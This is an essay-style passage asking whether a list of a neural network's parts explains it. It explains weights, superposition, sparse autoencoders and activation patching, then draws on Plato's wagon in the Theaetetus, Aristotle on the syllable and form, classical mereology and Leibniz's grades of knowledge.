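# Does a list of a neural network's components explain it, or must an explanation also say what sets the network apart?

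## The question, and the parts of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program made of simple arithmetic units. Its behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Some companies keep their models' weights private, and others publish them. On 27 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI put all the weights of its model Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, along with a technical report, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and anyone with enough storage can download them, run the model and alter it.

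So every part of Kimi K3 is public. Yet people who build such models say that nobody understands how they work. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an April 2025 essay that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and Axios reported much the same admission from the industry in *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a large survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives a reason: developers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

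If that is right, a person can have all the parts of a thing and still not understand it. They might also need to know how the parts fit together. Or an explanation might have to go further and distinguish the network from other networks, what it did from what it might have done instead, or one account of how it works from rival accounts.

Neither a network's size nor an incomplete release does much to resolve the puzzle. A person reading one weight a second would need about 89,000 years to get through Kimi K3, but a computer can read the weights easily, and very small networks raise the same question. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the recipe for the training data. That is a real gap, but it mostly concerns how the weights got their values. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights,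 data and training code, and one can still ask how that model works.

### Weights, neurons and layers

The smallest unit is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. For example, a neuron using this rule might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −2, and a bias of −0.5. If the inputs are 1 and 0.25, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the neuron outputs 1. If they are 0.2 and 0.9, the sum is 0.4 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −1.9, and it outputs 0. The output, called the neuron's activation, changes with the input, while the weights are fixed after training.

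Training works by gradient descent. Suppose the inputs 1 and 0.25 should have given 2 but gave 1. The squared error is (1 − 2)² = 1. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to each adjustable number, which is −2 for the first weight, −0.5 for the second and −2 for the bias. Training then moves each number a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 2.2 and −1.95 and the bias becomes −0.3. The same inputs now give about 1.41, and the squared error falls to about 0.35. For a language model, training adjusts all the weights together in this way over a huge body of text, without anyone deciding what a given neuron is for. The error is larger when the model gave less probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next.

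Even with all three of the little neuron's numbers on the page, we can't say what it detects without knowing what its inputs represent. If they are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, it responds where the left one is clearly brighter than the right, which makes it a crude edge detector. If they are the incomes of two households, the same arithmetic makes it respond to inequality in one direction. Under either reading, we still don't know what the rest of the network does with the output.

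Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the outputs of earlier layers. Most current language models are transformers, a design that also contains attention heads. At each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give each token it can access, and brings over a weighted mixture of their information. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention heads mostly move information between positions in the text, while the layers of neurons transform it and often supply stored facts.

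Neither kind of component overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the total after layer *n* is

*h*ₙ = *h*₀ + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + (*a*₂ + *m*₂) + … + (*a*ₙ + *m*ₙ)

where *h*₀ stands for the input tokens, and *a* and *m* for what the attention heads and the neurons of each layer added. Because it is a sum, one can ask what each component put in. The terms are not independent, however. Every later term is computed from the total so far, so taking out an early one changes those that follow.

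### Features, circuits and experiments

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. They consider a network understood when knowing its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or do something practical such as control it better.

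Breaking the network into parts is already hard, because a single neuron, the obvious candidate for a part, often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. If a layer has a thousand activations, its state at any moment is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the presence of French text, for example, may push that point in a particular direction.

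Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. For example, three features could share two activations if their directions were (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is found by multiplying the state by the feature's direction, entry by entry, adding the products, and setting negative results to zero. If only one feature is present, it reads 1 and the others read 0. If two are present, each reads 0.5, which is weaker but still usable. If all three are present, the directions cancel and everything reads 0. So sharing works as long as few features are present at a time. All three features change the first activation, which would explain the puzzling neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis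 for large language models, since neurons can respond this way for other reasons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. It turns the activations *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* by adding up the dictionary directions *D* in the amounts that *z* specifies. Training makes the following quantity small:

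‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ (|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is large when the copy is poor, and the second is large when the copy draws heavily on the dictionary; λ sets the balance between them. Such dictionaries can have millions of entries. The entries have no names, so people or other language models describe each one from the texts that activate it most strongly. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this method breaks up the activations, which the network's mechanisms work on, and not the mechanisms themselves. Barez and colleagues likewise call features "units of analysis rather than complete explanations".

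A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour of a network. Researchers judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces what the whole network does. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour, and components outside it may still handle unusual cases.

Most of the causal evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. The first is ablation, in which researchers remove or blank a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and see what changes. The results can mislead. A network may have a second route to the same output, so removing an important component may change little. Blanking a component can also put the network into a state that never occurred in training, which can itself cause odd behaviour.

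Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run into another to test its causal effect. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model completing "the capital of France is". Researchers replace one of its activations with the corresponding one from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and see whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. If the model's score for Paris exceeds its score for Rome by 4 points before the patch and by 1 point after it, the component has an effect of 3 points. The method identifies components that affect the difference between the two answers, but it can't detect what both runs have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

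### Four things a person might offer as an explanation

Barez and colleagues describe a case from 2021 in which the network is small enough to examine part by part. It is a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no layers of neurons. Given a sequence such as A B C A B, it tends to continue with C.

Somebody asked to explain this could list the heads with all their weights, and could also label each head with what it responds to. For example, one head in the first layer attends to the token just before the current one, and one in the second layer, called an induction head, attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token.

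They could also describe the organisation, which is how the components are connected, ordered and timed. The first-layer head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. At the second B, the induction head gives most weight to positions that carry a trace of B, so it attends mostly to C. If the order of the layers were swapped, there would be no trace yet for the induction head to use.

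Or they could state roles, meaning what each component contributes to a particular behaviour. In continuing a repeated sequence, the early head supplies the trace and the induction head retrieves the token. A role always belongs to a named behaviour, and the same early head may contribute something different to another one. Ablating induction heads in attention-only models weakens the models' ability to pick up patterns from their input, which gives this account some support.

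It is easy to confuse a component's label with its role. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish them: one may describe what causes a component to activate or what happens downstream once it has, and preferably both. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates the difference with an analogy. If block letters are thrown into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with that information. Similarly, a component's activation may track French text without the network using that information.

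A network's parts are harder to separate from their organisation than those of a machine one can take apart, because the weights are themselves the connections. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 therefore gets the connections too. Millière and Buckner think this is still not enough for an explanation. They argue that one could in principle write out a language model as one enormous mathematical function, but that this description alone would be useless for explaining the model's behaviour in a specific context. They want an explanation to identify the parts, their causal interactions, and the organisation through which these produce the behaviour.

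One of Sharkey and colleagues' tests of understanding is whether a person can predict a network's outputs from knowledge of its mechanisms. Anyone with the weights and a computer can predict every output exactly by running the model, but this doesn't meet the test because it takes no knowledge of the mechanisms. Downloading the weights does let people carry out every ablation and patch they can think of, though someone still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

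### Three ways to tell a thing apart

This leaves open whether an explanation must also distinguish the network from something else. An explanation that does so is a distinguishing account, and it can take three forms. A car that will not start one morning illustrates each.

An identifying mark is something true of this system and of no other in the comparison. The car's number plate is an example. A dent in the left door might identify the car among ten in a car park but not in a whole city, so whether a feature is an identifying mark depends on the comparison.

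A contrast is the alternative in a question of the form "why this rather than that?". Suppose someone asks why a car will not start today when it started yesterday, and the answer is that the headlights stayed on all night. That answer leaves out everything that was the same on both days, such as the fuel and the spark plugs. The answer changes with the contrast. If the question is instead why the car will not start when the neighbour's does, and her headlights were also on all night, the relevant fact may be that her battery is newer.

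Exclusion of rivals means having evidence that would have come out differently if another account of the system were true. A car engine that stays silent could mean a flat battery or a broken starter motor. If the car starts once a neighbour attaches jump leads, the starter motor works, because the extra current would not have helped a broken one.

An account can do one of these things without doing the others. The number plate picks out exactly one car but doesn't explain why it is silent. The story about the headlights explains the difference between today and yesterday, but it might be false until somebody tests it with the jump leads. That test shows whether the battery or the starter is at fault, but not why the battery went flat last night. A flat battery, however well established, doesn't single out this car, since plenty of others have one.

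The same holds for networks. A checksum, a short code computed from the file of weights, identifies Kimi K3 for all practical purposes but doesn't explain anything it does. Activation patching is built around a contrast, such as why a network answers "Paris" rather than "Rome". Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, in which case testing outputs alone could not rule out rival explanations of the mechanism. The strictest requirement for ruling out rivals is identifiability, which means that the evidence and the stated criteria single out exactly one explanation.

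The ten cases that follow test the three forms separately, because we could not tell from a case with all three which of them an explanation needs. The first, from Plato, is a wagon whose owner may or may not be able to name its hundred timbers. For each case, we ask what somebody listed, what the list left unexplained, and what, if anything, explained it.

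## Plato's wagon and the list of its hundred timbers

Plato's *Theaetetus*, which Harold North Fowler translated into English in 1921, is a conversation about what knowledge is. Plato probably wrote it shortly after 369 BC, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*. Socrates asks most of the questions, and Theaetetus, a boy gifted in mathematics, tries to answer them with his teacher, Theodorus, present.

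Theaetetus first lists kinds of knowledge, such as geometry, astronomy, arithmetic and cobbling. Socrates rejects the list because he wants the one thing they all have in common, and he offers a definition of clay as an example of a better answer: clay is earth mixed with water. This definition names the components and says how they are combined, so Socrates does not object to naming components as such. The wagon comes up much later, after he has argued Theaetetus out of two more answers, that knowledge is perception and that it is true judgement.

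### From the jury to the dream

Socrates uses the example of a trial to separate knowledge from true judgement. Only someone who saw the robbery could know what happened, but a skilled speaker persuades the judges of the truth in the short time the water-clock allows. The judges then have a true judgement about the robbery without knowing what happened.

This reminds Theaetetus of something he heard, that knowledge is true judgement with a *logos* and that things without a *logos* are unknowable. The Greek word can mean speech, a statement or an explanation, and it is often translated as "account" because that word is about equally vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the jury may also be a counterexample to this proposal, since judges who have heard the speeches can presumably give some account of the robbery. Socrates doesn't raise this objection. He asks which things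 have accounts, and when Theaetetus can't remember, he offers a theory that he says he heard as if in a dream.

In the dream, everything consists of primary elements, which people can only name. Even saying that an element "is", or calling it "this" or "each", adds a word that applies to everything, whereas an account of an element would have to apply to that element alone. A complex consists of elements woven together, and its account consists of their names woven together. People can therefore perceive elements but know only complexes.

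Gail Fine (1979), in *Knowledge and Logos in the Theaetetus*, sets out the reasoning behind this. Knowing a thing requires an account of it, and an account lists the thing's elements. An element has no elements of its own, so it has no account and nobody can know it. In Fine's view, "account" here can mean a statement of what a thing is, rather than just any sentence about it. People can say true things about an element, but none of these truths explains what it is.

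The dream may be Plato's answer to a rival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he probably had in mind Antisthenes, another follower of Socrates, who held that nobody can define what silver is, only say what it is like, for instance tin. Ludwig Wittgenstein later recognised the passage as a forerunner of logical atomism, the theory he had shared with Bertrand Russell that statements are built up from names of simple things.

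Patramanis (2023), in *Knowledge In Terms of Logos In Plato's Theaetetus*, points out that the dreamer never explains what weaving the elements together adds to a list of them. This gap matters for any inventory, because the same components can be arranged differently. The words "Brutus", "killed" and "Caesar" can say that Brutus killed Caesar or that Caesar killed Brutus, and a car has the same components as a heap of its parts.

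### The syllable SO

Socrates tests the dream on letters and syllables, which suit it because Greek used one word for both "letter" and "element", and another for both "syllable" and "combination". He asks Theaetetus for an account of SO, the first syllable of Socrates' name, and Theaetetus answers "S and O". When Socrates asks for an account of S, Theaetetus says there can't be one, because S is only a noise, like a hiss of the tongue.

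Socrates then asks whether a syllable is just its letters or a single new thing that arises when they combine. If it is just its letters, someone who knows the syllable SO knows both S and O. But on the dream theory nobody can know either letter, so this person would know both while knowing neither, which Theaetetus calls monstrous.

Socrates argues that if the syllable SO is a single new thing, it has no parts. Anything with parts is the same as all its parts, but a single new thing would not be the same as its letters, so the letters can't be its parts. It can hardly have other parts, since it would be absurd to look for any besides the letters. The dreamer calls a thing without parts an element and holds that nobody can know an element, so nobody can know the syllable either. Letters and syllables are therefore equally knowable or equally unknowable, and the dreamer is wrong to claim that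 we can know syllables but not their letters.

The weak step is the claim that anything with parts is the same as all its parts. Theaetetus resists it, and Socrates wears him down with examples. Socrates says that six is the same as twice three, or four and two, or three and two and one. He adds that the number of feet in a fathom is the fathom, and the number of an army is the army. He also argues that a whole and "all of it" must be the same, because each is something that lacks nothing.

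Numbers are a convenient example because adding them in a different order gives the same total. Order does matter in a syllable, since the same two letters give SO or OS. An army has ranks and a chain of command, which the same soldiers scattered over a field would lack. According to Patramanis, Verity Harte and David Bostock both object that a mere sum of parts lacks the parts' arrangement. Harte adds a possibility that Socrates leaves out, which is that a whole can consist of parts and still differ from their sum, because it is the parts in a certain structure. Plato himself describes such wholes in the *Parmenides*, and Aristotle later used the syllable to argue for something similar.

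Harte also objects to the other half of the dilemma. She argues that a person can know two things jointly without knowing each of them separately. Patramanis gives the example of water, which a person can know without knowing what hydrogen and oxygen are. That seems right, but it doesn't help the dream theory much. On that theory, listing a thing's elements turns a true judgement about it into knowledge, and people who knew water before anyone had discovered hydrogen did not know it by listing its elements.

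Adding structure doesn't make the dream theory work either. The account "S followed by O" gives the letters and their order, but someone who knows neither letter still doesn't know what is being ordered. Fine thinks Plato rejects the theory for exactly this reason. On her reading, he holds that knowledge must be based on knowledge, so someone who happens to utter a correct explanation in Russian without understanding Russian does not know the thing explained. Anyone who accepts this principle can reject the theory without claiming that every whole is merely the sum of its parts.

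Scholars disagree about whether Socrates believes that claim himself. Bostock thinks he does. Patramanis thinks Socrates is only holding the dreamer to his own assumptions, since the weaving described in the dream is only listing. Socrates twice adds the phrase "according to our present view" when he draws a consequence, which gives Patramanis's reading some support.

Socrates then turns to his own experience and the boy's. A child learning to read spends the time telling the letters apart, by eye and by ear, so that their positions in words don't confuse him. A music pupil learns to follow each note and to say which string produced it. In both subjects the learner knows the elements more clearly than the compounds, which is the reverse of the dream. A child can't take the letter S apart, so knowing it can't consist in listing its components. But the child can distinguish S from the other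 letters and recognise it in a new word.

### The wagon and the spelling lesson

After finding problems with the dream theory, Socrates considers three other things people might mean by an account. The simplest is putting a thought into words. But anyone who can speak can do that sooner or later, so every true judgement, including the jury's, would count as knowledge.

Giving an account might instead mean going through a thing's elements. Socrates quotes the poet Hesiod's line that a wagon has a hundred pieces of wood. He admits that he couldn't name them and doubts that Theaetetus could. If asked what a wagon is, they would be satisfied with wheels, axle, body, rims and yoke. Someone who thinks that an account goes through the elements would find this as ridiculous as answering a question about Theaetetus's name with its syllables. On this view, Socrates and Theaetetus have a true judgement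 about the wagon, while whoever can go through all hundred pieces has technical knowledge of what a wagon is.

The longer list may not be the better one. "Axle" and "yoke" suggest what those parts are for, and a stranger might learn less about wagons from the names of a hundred timbers than from the five words. One could also object that the list would fit the same hundred timbers lying in a stack. Plato has Socrates raise neither objection. Socrates speaks of an "orderly" description and lets the list include the order of the elements, then returns to the schoolroom to argue that even this falls short of knowledge.

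In Greek, the names Theaetetus and Theodorus begin with the same syllable, THE, written with a theta for the TH and an epsilon for the E. A pupil who is still learning correctly begins "Theaetetus" with theta and epsilon, but begins "Theodorus" with tau, the letter for a plain T, and epsilon. Socrates and Theaetetus agree that such a pupil does not know the syllable, even in the name he spelled correctly.

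The pupil could be in the same condition with the second, third and fourth syllables and still write "Theaetetus" with all nine Greek letters in the right order. He would then have a true judgement about how to spell the name and would have gone through all its elements. That is everything the definition requires, but he wouldn't know the name.

A defender of the list can reply that the pupil's mistake was in another word. Someone who writes "receive" correctly and then writes "decieve" surely knows how to spell "receive". In that everyday sense the pupil knows how to spell "Theaetetus", and Socrates' argument fails. But the claim about the wagon was that the full list gives technical knowledge, the kind a grammarian or wheelwright has, and an expert must be able to handle the next word or wagon. The pupil can't, although he wrote the same letters a grammarian would have written. So I think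 the objection defeats the list as evidence of expertise but doesn't rule it out as a way of knowing one fact.

The defender could also require that the pupil get the name right reliably and not by luck. But Patramanis doesn't think the pupil was lucky. A pupil who has learned one name by heart will write it correctly every time, and Patramanis thinks Plato is excluding this kind of parroting. The defender would have to require reliability across many names. That is reasonable, but a list of the letters in one name doesn't provide it.

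The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the pupil lacks the principles by which letters form syllables and syllables form names. With them, he could explain why the name is spelled as it is, including why it begins with a theta rather than a tau. The list of letters doesn't explain this contrast, because it shows that theta comes first but not why a tau would be wrong. For the wagon, the corresponding knowledge would be why one timber rather than another goes in a given place. An apprentice who could recite all hundred timbers might still lack this knowledge and so have trouble building another wagon.

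### The brightest body in the sky

Socrates says that most people would define "account" differently, as the ability to state some mark by which a thing differs from everything else. The sun, for instance, can be identified as the brightest of the heavenly bodies that go round the earth. A description that fits many things is an account of all of them, so an account of one thing alone must fit only that thing.

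Plato's description of the sun as the brightest body that goes round the earth is an identifying mark, in the sense used here. In modern astronomy the sun does not go round the earth, so the description picks out the moon instead. Even in the old astronomy, where it does pick out the sun, it does not explain why the sun is bright.

Socrates asks what a person must have in mind to make a true judgement about Theaetetus. If the judgement contains no distinguishing mark, only that this is a man with a nose, eyes and a mouth, it is no more about Theaetetus than about Theodorus or any stranger. Adding a snub nose and bulging eyes doesn't help, because Socrates has those too. The judgement is about Theaetetus only once his particular snub nose and other features have left an impression in memory that differs from the impressions of other snub noses. That impression lets Socrates recognise him the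 next day.

A true judgement about Theaetetus therefore already includes what sets him apart. Socrates says that telling someone who has this judgement to add the distinguishing mark is like a blind man giving directions, because they are being told to acquire what they already have.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because recognising a person is different from being able to say how one does it. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but would struggle to give a description of the face that fits nobody else. The definition required the ability to state the mark, which goes beyond the ability to recognise. Patramanis reports that Myles Burnyeat takes the mark to be something the senses can detect, which may make the two abilities seem close, but seeing a face still doesn't give someone the words to describe it. Fine also thinks that Plato perhaps relies too much on descriptions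 when he decides what a judgement is about. Someone who points across a room and says "he is asleep" can make a true judgement about Theaetetus without a description that fits only him.

To judge something about Theaetetus in a small gathering, we may only need to tell him from the others present, while the definition requires a mark that separates him from everything else. So the objection that the mark is redundant fails for some marks, but it holds if the judgement already contains the mark that the account is supposed to add.

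Whether a stated mark would give knowledge is another matter. A boy could learn by heart that the sun is the brightest body going round the earth, just as the pupil could learn his nine letters. Socrates has a further argument that covers this case. Perhaps "adding an account" means knowing the difference and not merely having a true judgement about it. But then knowledge is true judgement plus knowledge of a difference, and the word to be defined has turned up in the definition. If *K* stands for knowledge, *J* for true judgement and *m*(*x*) for the mark of a thing *x*, the definition reads

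*K*(*x*) = *J*(*x*) + *K*(*m*(*x*))

To find out what knowledge of the mark is, one has to apply the definition again:

*K*(*x*) = *J*(*x*) + *J*(*m*(*x*)) + *K*(*m*(*m*(*x*)))

The Stanford Encyclopedia draws out this regress. However often one repeats the step, a *K* remains on the right-hand side.

This argument works as an objection to a definition of knowledge, but it does not show that marks are useless, or that one can know a thing without knowing how it differs from others. It also applies to lists of parts, since one can ask whether the wagon's owner knows that these are its hundred timbers or only has a true judgement about it. Patramanis concludes that the argument defeats every definition of knowledge as true judgement plus an account, whatever an account is. If the account is another true judgement, it needs an account in turn, and if it is knowledge, the definition is circular.

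### Why the dialogue ends without an answer

Socrates and Theaetetus run out of meanings of "account" to try, and Socrates leaves to answer the charges against him in court. Scholars disagree about whether Plato had an answer himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes Revisionists, who suspect that he was working through a problem he hadn't solved, from Unitarians, who think that he had a view and was showing how other people's failed. On the Unitarian reading that the encyclopedia finds most plausible, Plato wanted to show that nobody can build a theory of knowledge without the Forms, the unchanging things that earlier dialogues such as the *Republic* treat as the true objects of knowledge.

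The encyclopedia sides with the Unitarians because it would be odd for Plato to abandon his own view without mentioning it. In the *Meno* and elsewhere, Plato has Socrates defend a view very like the one that fails in the *Theaetetus*, except that the account must give the reason why a judgement is true. Socrates never examines that version in the *Theaetetus*. He examines accounts as speech, as lists of parts such as the wagon's timbers, and as distinguishing marks. Rowe (2009), in *The Theaetetus, and the preferred Socratic–Platonic account of knowledge*, also takes true belief with an account to be Plato's preferred view, despite the dialogue's ending.

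Patramanis thinks the impasse is genuine and Plato hid no answer in the text. His reading of the last argument somewhat weakens the point about silence. If the argument applies to every kind of account, it also applies to reasons, since one can ask whether a person knows the reason or only has a true judgement about it. Plato would then have had no need to examine his older version separately. The spelling lesson still supports the encyclopedia's view on one point, because a reason why the name begins with a theta would also help the pupil spell "Theodorus", while a longer list would not.

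Fine offers a way for Plato to keep the requirement that all knowledge involves an account. If every account mentions things that one must also know, and those need accounts too, then the chain of accounts must stop somewhere, go on forever or circle back. The dreamer stopped it at unknowable elements. Fine thinks Plato lets it circle back within a subject such as grammar or music. On this view, knowing a letter means being able to relate it to the other letters, and anyone who can do this can give many accounts of one thing. Burnyeat also sees the beginnings of this idea in the dialogue, but according to Fine, he takes it as evidence that Plato has given up the requirement.

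Fine's proposal accounts well for the pupil's mistake, since someone who had mastered how theta and tau relate to each other and to the sounds of Greek would not write a tau in "Theodorus". It also explains how one can know elements that have no parts. But it implies that knowing any one letter requires a grasp of much of the alphabet, so it is unclear what to say about a child who has learned only three. Plato never states the proposal outright, and its best support in the text is Socrates' remark that children learn their letters by telling them apart.

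## Aristotle and Leibniz on arrangement, purpose and sufficient marks

Socrates asked Theaetetus whether the syllable SO is just its letters or a new thing without parts. In the *Metaphysics*, Plato's pupil Aristotle uses the syllable BA to look for a third answer.

Aristotle begins by advising us to ask why these bricks and stones are a house, rather than why a house is a house, which is uninformative because everything is itself. Stephen Menn's draft chapter *Metaphysics Z17-H* traces this advice to Aristotle's work on scientific method, where thunder is one of his models. People first recognise thunder as a noise in the clouds, then ask why the noise occurs. Aristotle's answer, that fire goes out in the clouds, gives them a definition that includes the cause. He was wrong about the cause, but he had noticed that people can identify a thing before they know why it occurs.

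The matching question for the syllable is why B and A are BA, rather than AB or two separate letters. If someone separates the letters, they still exist but the syllable doesn't, so the syllable must be its letters and something else. Aristotle makes the same point about flesh, which he treats as consisting of fire and earth.

It is tempting to add that something else to the list. Call it X, and suppose that it is a third element. The syllable then consists of B, A and X, and one can ask what makes these three into a syllable. If the answer is a fourth element, Y, the question comes back, and the list never ends:

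B, A → B, A, X → B, A, X, Y → …

If X were instead a compound, it would have at least two elements of its own, since a compound of one element would just be that element. Something would then have to unite those elements. Aristotle concludes that X is neither an element nor a compound of elements. He calls it a principle, meaning what causes these letters to be this syllable.

Menn notices that the argument from separating the letters applies to more than syllables. If a B hangs two feet above an A on a wall, that combination also ends when someone moves a letter. He replies on Aristotle's behalf that here too a relation exists besides the letters, but it doesn't make them one thing. We therefore can't use the argument to work out what distinguishes a syllable from a heap. But it does show that a list of elements is incomplete for both, because a list of the letters on the wall also omits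 the distance between them.

If X could exist apart from the letters, something would still have to attach it to them, so calling X a principle would not stop the regress. In Menn's reconstruction, X is "with the B before the A". This order cannot exist without a B and an A, so nothing further has to attach it to them. Menn compares it to snubness, Aristotle's example of a shape that only a nose can have. The comparison also answers Socrates' argument that a syllable distinct from its letters would be simple, and that no account of it could therefore be given. We can explain the order by explaining what it is for B and A to stand in it, just as we explain snubness by explaining what it is for a nose to be snub.

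### Thresholds, houses and two-footed animals

A list of materials can leave out many things besides their order. Democritus, who thought that everything consists of atoms, recognised three kinds of difference between things: shape, position and order. Aristotle thought there were many more. Honey-water is made by blending, a bundle by tying and a box by nailing. Breakfast differs from dinner in its time, and a threshold differs from a lintel in its position, since the same beam is a threshold at the bottom of a doorway and a lintel at the top.

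The beam is harder to explain with a list of components than the syllable is. Whether the beam serves as a threshold or a lintel, the list has only one entry. Menn observes that in such cases there don't seem to be several elements for a cause to unite. Moving the beam from the floor to the top of the doorway doesn't change how its fibres are connected, so telling a threshold from a lintel requires looking at the rest of the doorway.

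Aristotle compares three ways to define a house. Defining it as stones, bricks and timbers describes its matter, which is only potentially a house, since the same materials could lie in a builder's yard. Defining it as a shelter for belongings and living beings describes what he calls its actuality or form, which here is its function. A third kind of definition combines the two, as in "a covering consisting of bricks and stones laid thus and thus". Aristotle thinks the essence belongs to the form, so he prefers the second definition to the first.

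The function explains things that the bricks don't, such as why there is a roof and why the walls enclose a space. But a tent is a shelter too, and a builder who knew only that the client wanted shelter wouldn't know what to order or how to lay it. Aristotle notes that a function limits the choice of materials, since nobody can make a saw out of wool, but doesn't always fix it. Knowing the material doesn't settle the function either, because wood can become a chest or a bed. For somebody who wants to understand a particular house, the combined definition seems the best of the three.

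Another way to define a thing is by its genus, the wider class it belongs to, and its differentia, what marks it off within that class. Aristotle often uses the example of man defined as a two-footed animal. He asks why this definition describes one thing and not two, an animal and something two-footed. If "animal" and "two-footed" were just items on a list, something would have to unite them, and the regress would start again.

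Aristotle answers that genus and differentia are related as bronze and roundness are in a bronze sphere. The bronze could have had another shape, and its roundness makes it actually a sphere. In the same way, an animal could be of many kinds, and the differentia determines which kind it is. Menn considers this the same solution as before, because being two-footed presupposes an animal, much as snubness presupposes a nose. He applies the pattern to the syllable too, with B and A as the genus and "with the B before the A" as the differentia.

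"Two-footed" is a poor identifying mark for humans, since birds are two-footed animals too. A threshold's position is a better mark because it distinguishes the threshold from the lintel. Its position also makes the beam a threshold, so in this case the same fact both identifies and explains the threshold.

### The case for "same parts, same whole"

Many philosophers deny that a difference in arrangement alone can make two things out of the same parts. Mereology is the study of parts and wholes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) traces it to disputes before Socrates. Cotnoir (2013) surveys challenges to classical mereology in *Strange Parts*, but calls it the dominant theory. David Lewis defended it in *Parts of Classes* (1991), arguing that someone who already believes in some cats takes on no further commitment by believing in the whole they compose, because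 the whole just is the cats.

Varzi (2008), in *The Extensionality of Parthood and Composition*, states the view precisely. A proper part is any part other than the whole itself. A whole is a sum of some things if they are all parts of it and every part of it overlaps at least one of them. Classical mereologists accept two principles:

- If *x* and *y* are composite and have the same proper parts, then *x* = *y*.
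- If *x* and *y* are sums of the same things, then *x* = *y*.

The principle about sums is stronger than the principle about proper parts. Suppose three blocks in a row make up two wholes, one with the left-hand pair as a part and the other with the right-hand pair. The wholes would have different proper parts, so the principle about proper parts would allow them. The principle about sums would rule them out, because both would be sums of the same three blocks.

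Critics usually object with examples like Varzi's toy house, which is made of wooden pieces. If somebody takes the pieces apart, the house is gone but the wood remains, so the house and the wood seem to be two things with the same parts. *An Extensional Mereology for Structured Entities* starts from a similar intuition, with a picture of a finished puzzle beside one of the same pieces in a bunch.

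A defender can reply that the shelf holds one object, described in two ways. Varzi compares this to the number of planets, now counted as eight. The number of planets could have been odd and eight could not, but nobody concludes that they are two different numbers. Another reply, which Lewis also used, counts periods of a thing's existence among its parts. If the wood existed before anyone built the house, it has early parts that the house lacks.

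Varzi also argues that anyone who distinguishes the house from its wood should distinguish the roof from the roof's wood. The roof is then part of the house but not part of the mere wood, so the house and the wood don't have the same parts, and the example fails. He repeats the argument for smaller and smaller parts. If there are smallest parts, the argument stops there, and he can only ask why these alone should be able to make two things at once. He admits that neither side has a conclusive argument.

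According to Varzi, the critic Kit Fine argues that treating every such difference as a matter of description has intolerable consequences for how language works. Kathrin Koslicki's reply appeals more directly to structure. If a thing has one proper part, it should have another that doesn't overlap the first, because something must make up the difference. So if the wood is a proper part of the house, the house should have another part, which Koslicki says is its structure.

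Her answer is consistent with both mereological principles, because it counts the structure as a part that the house has and the wood lacks. The disagreement is over whether a list of the timbers includes all the parts. But if the structure is another part, Aristotle would ask what unites it with the wood. Menn's solution for the syllable applies here only if the structure depends on these particular pieces. A floor plan that a thousand houses share could exist without this wood, so something would still have to connect the two.

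Even if Lewis is right, his principle concerns how many things there are. Suppose two letter tiles spell BA on Monday and AB on Tuesday. A classical mereologist can say that the tiles form one object on both days, in two arrangements. But an explanation of why it spells BA on Monday must still include the order of the tiles. So the mereological defence gives little support to the idea that a list of parts explains what the whole does.

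### The assayer's gold

In his short 1684 essay *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas*, the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz distinguished grades of knowledge partly by identifying marks.

Knowledge of a thing is clear if it is enough to recognise the thing, and obscure if it isn't. Someone who remembers a flower too vaguely to pick it out from others nearby has only obscure knowledge of it. Clear knowledge is still confused if the person can't list the marks by which they recognise the thing. Everyone who sees red can tell it from green, but nobody can explain red to a blind man. Painters can often tell that a picture is bad but say only that it lacks a certain something. Socrates passed over this difference between recognising Theaetetus and being able to say how one recognises him.

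Knowledge is distinct when a person can list enough marks. Leibniz's example is an assayer, whose job is to test metals, and who has marks and tests that suffice to tell gold from all similar bodies. The marks Leibniz mentions include weight, colour and solubility in aqua fortis, or nitric acid. (The last is a mistake: gold resists nitric acid and silver dissolves in it, which is why assayers found the acid useful.)

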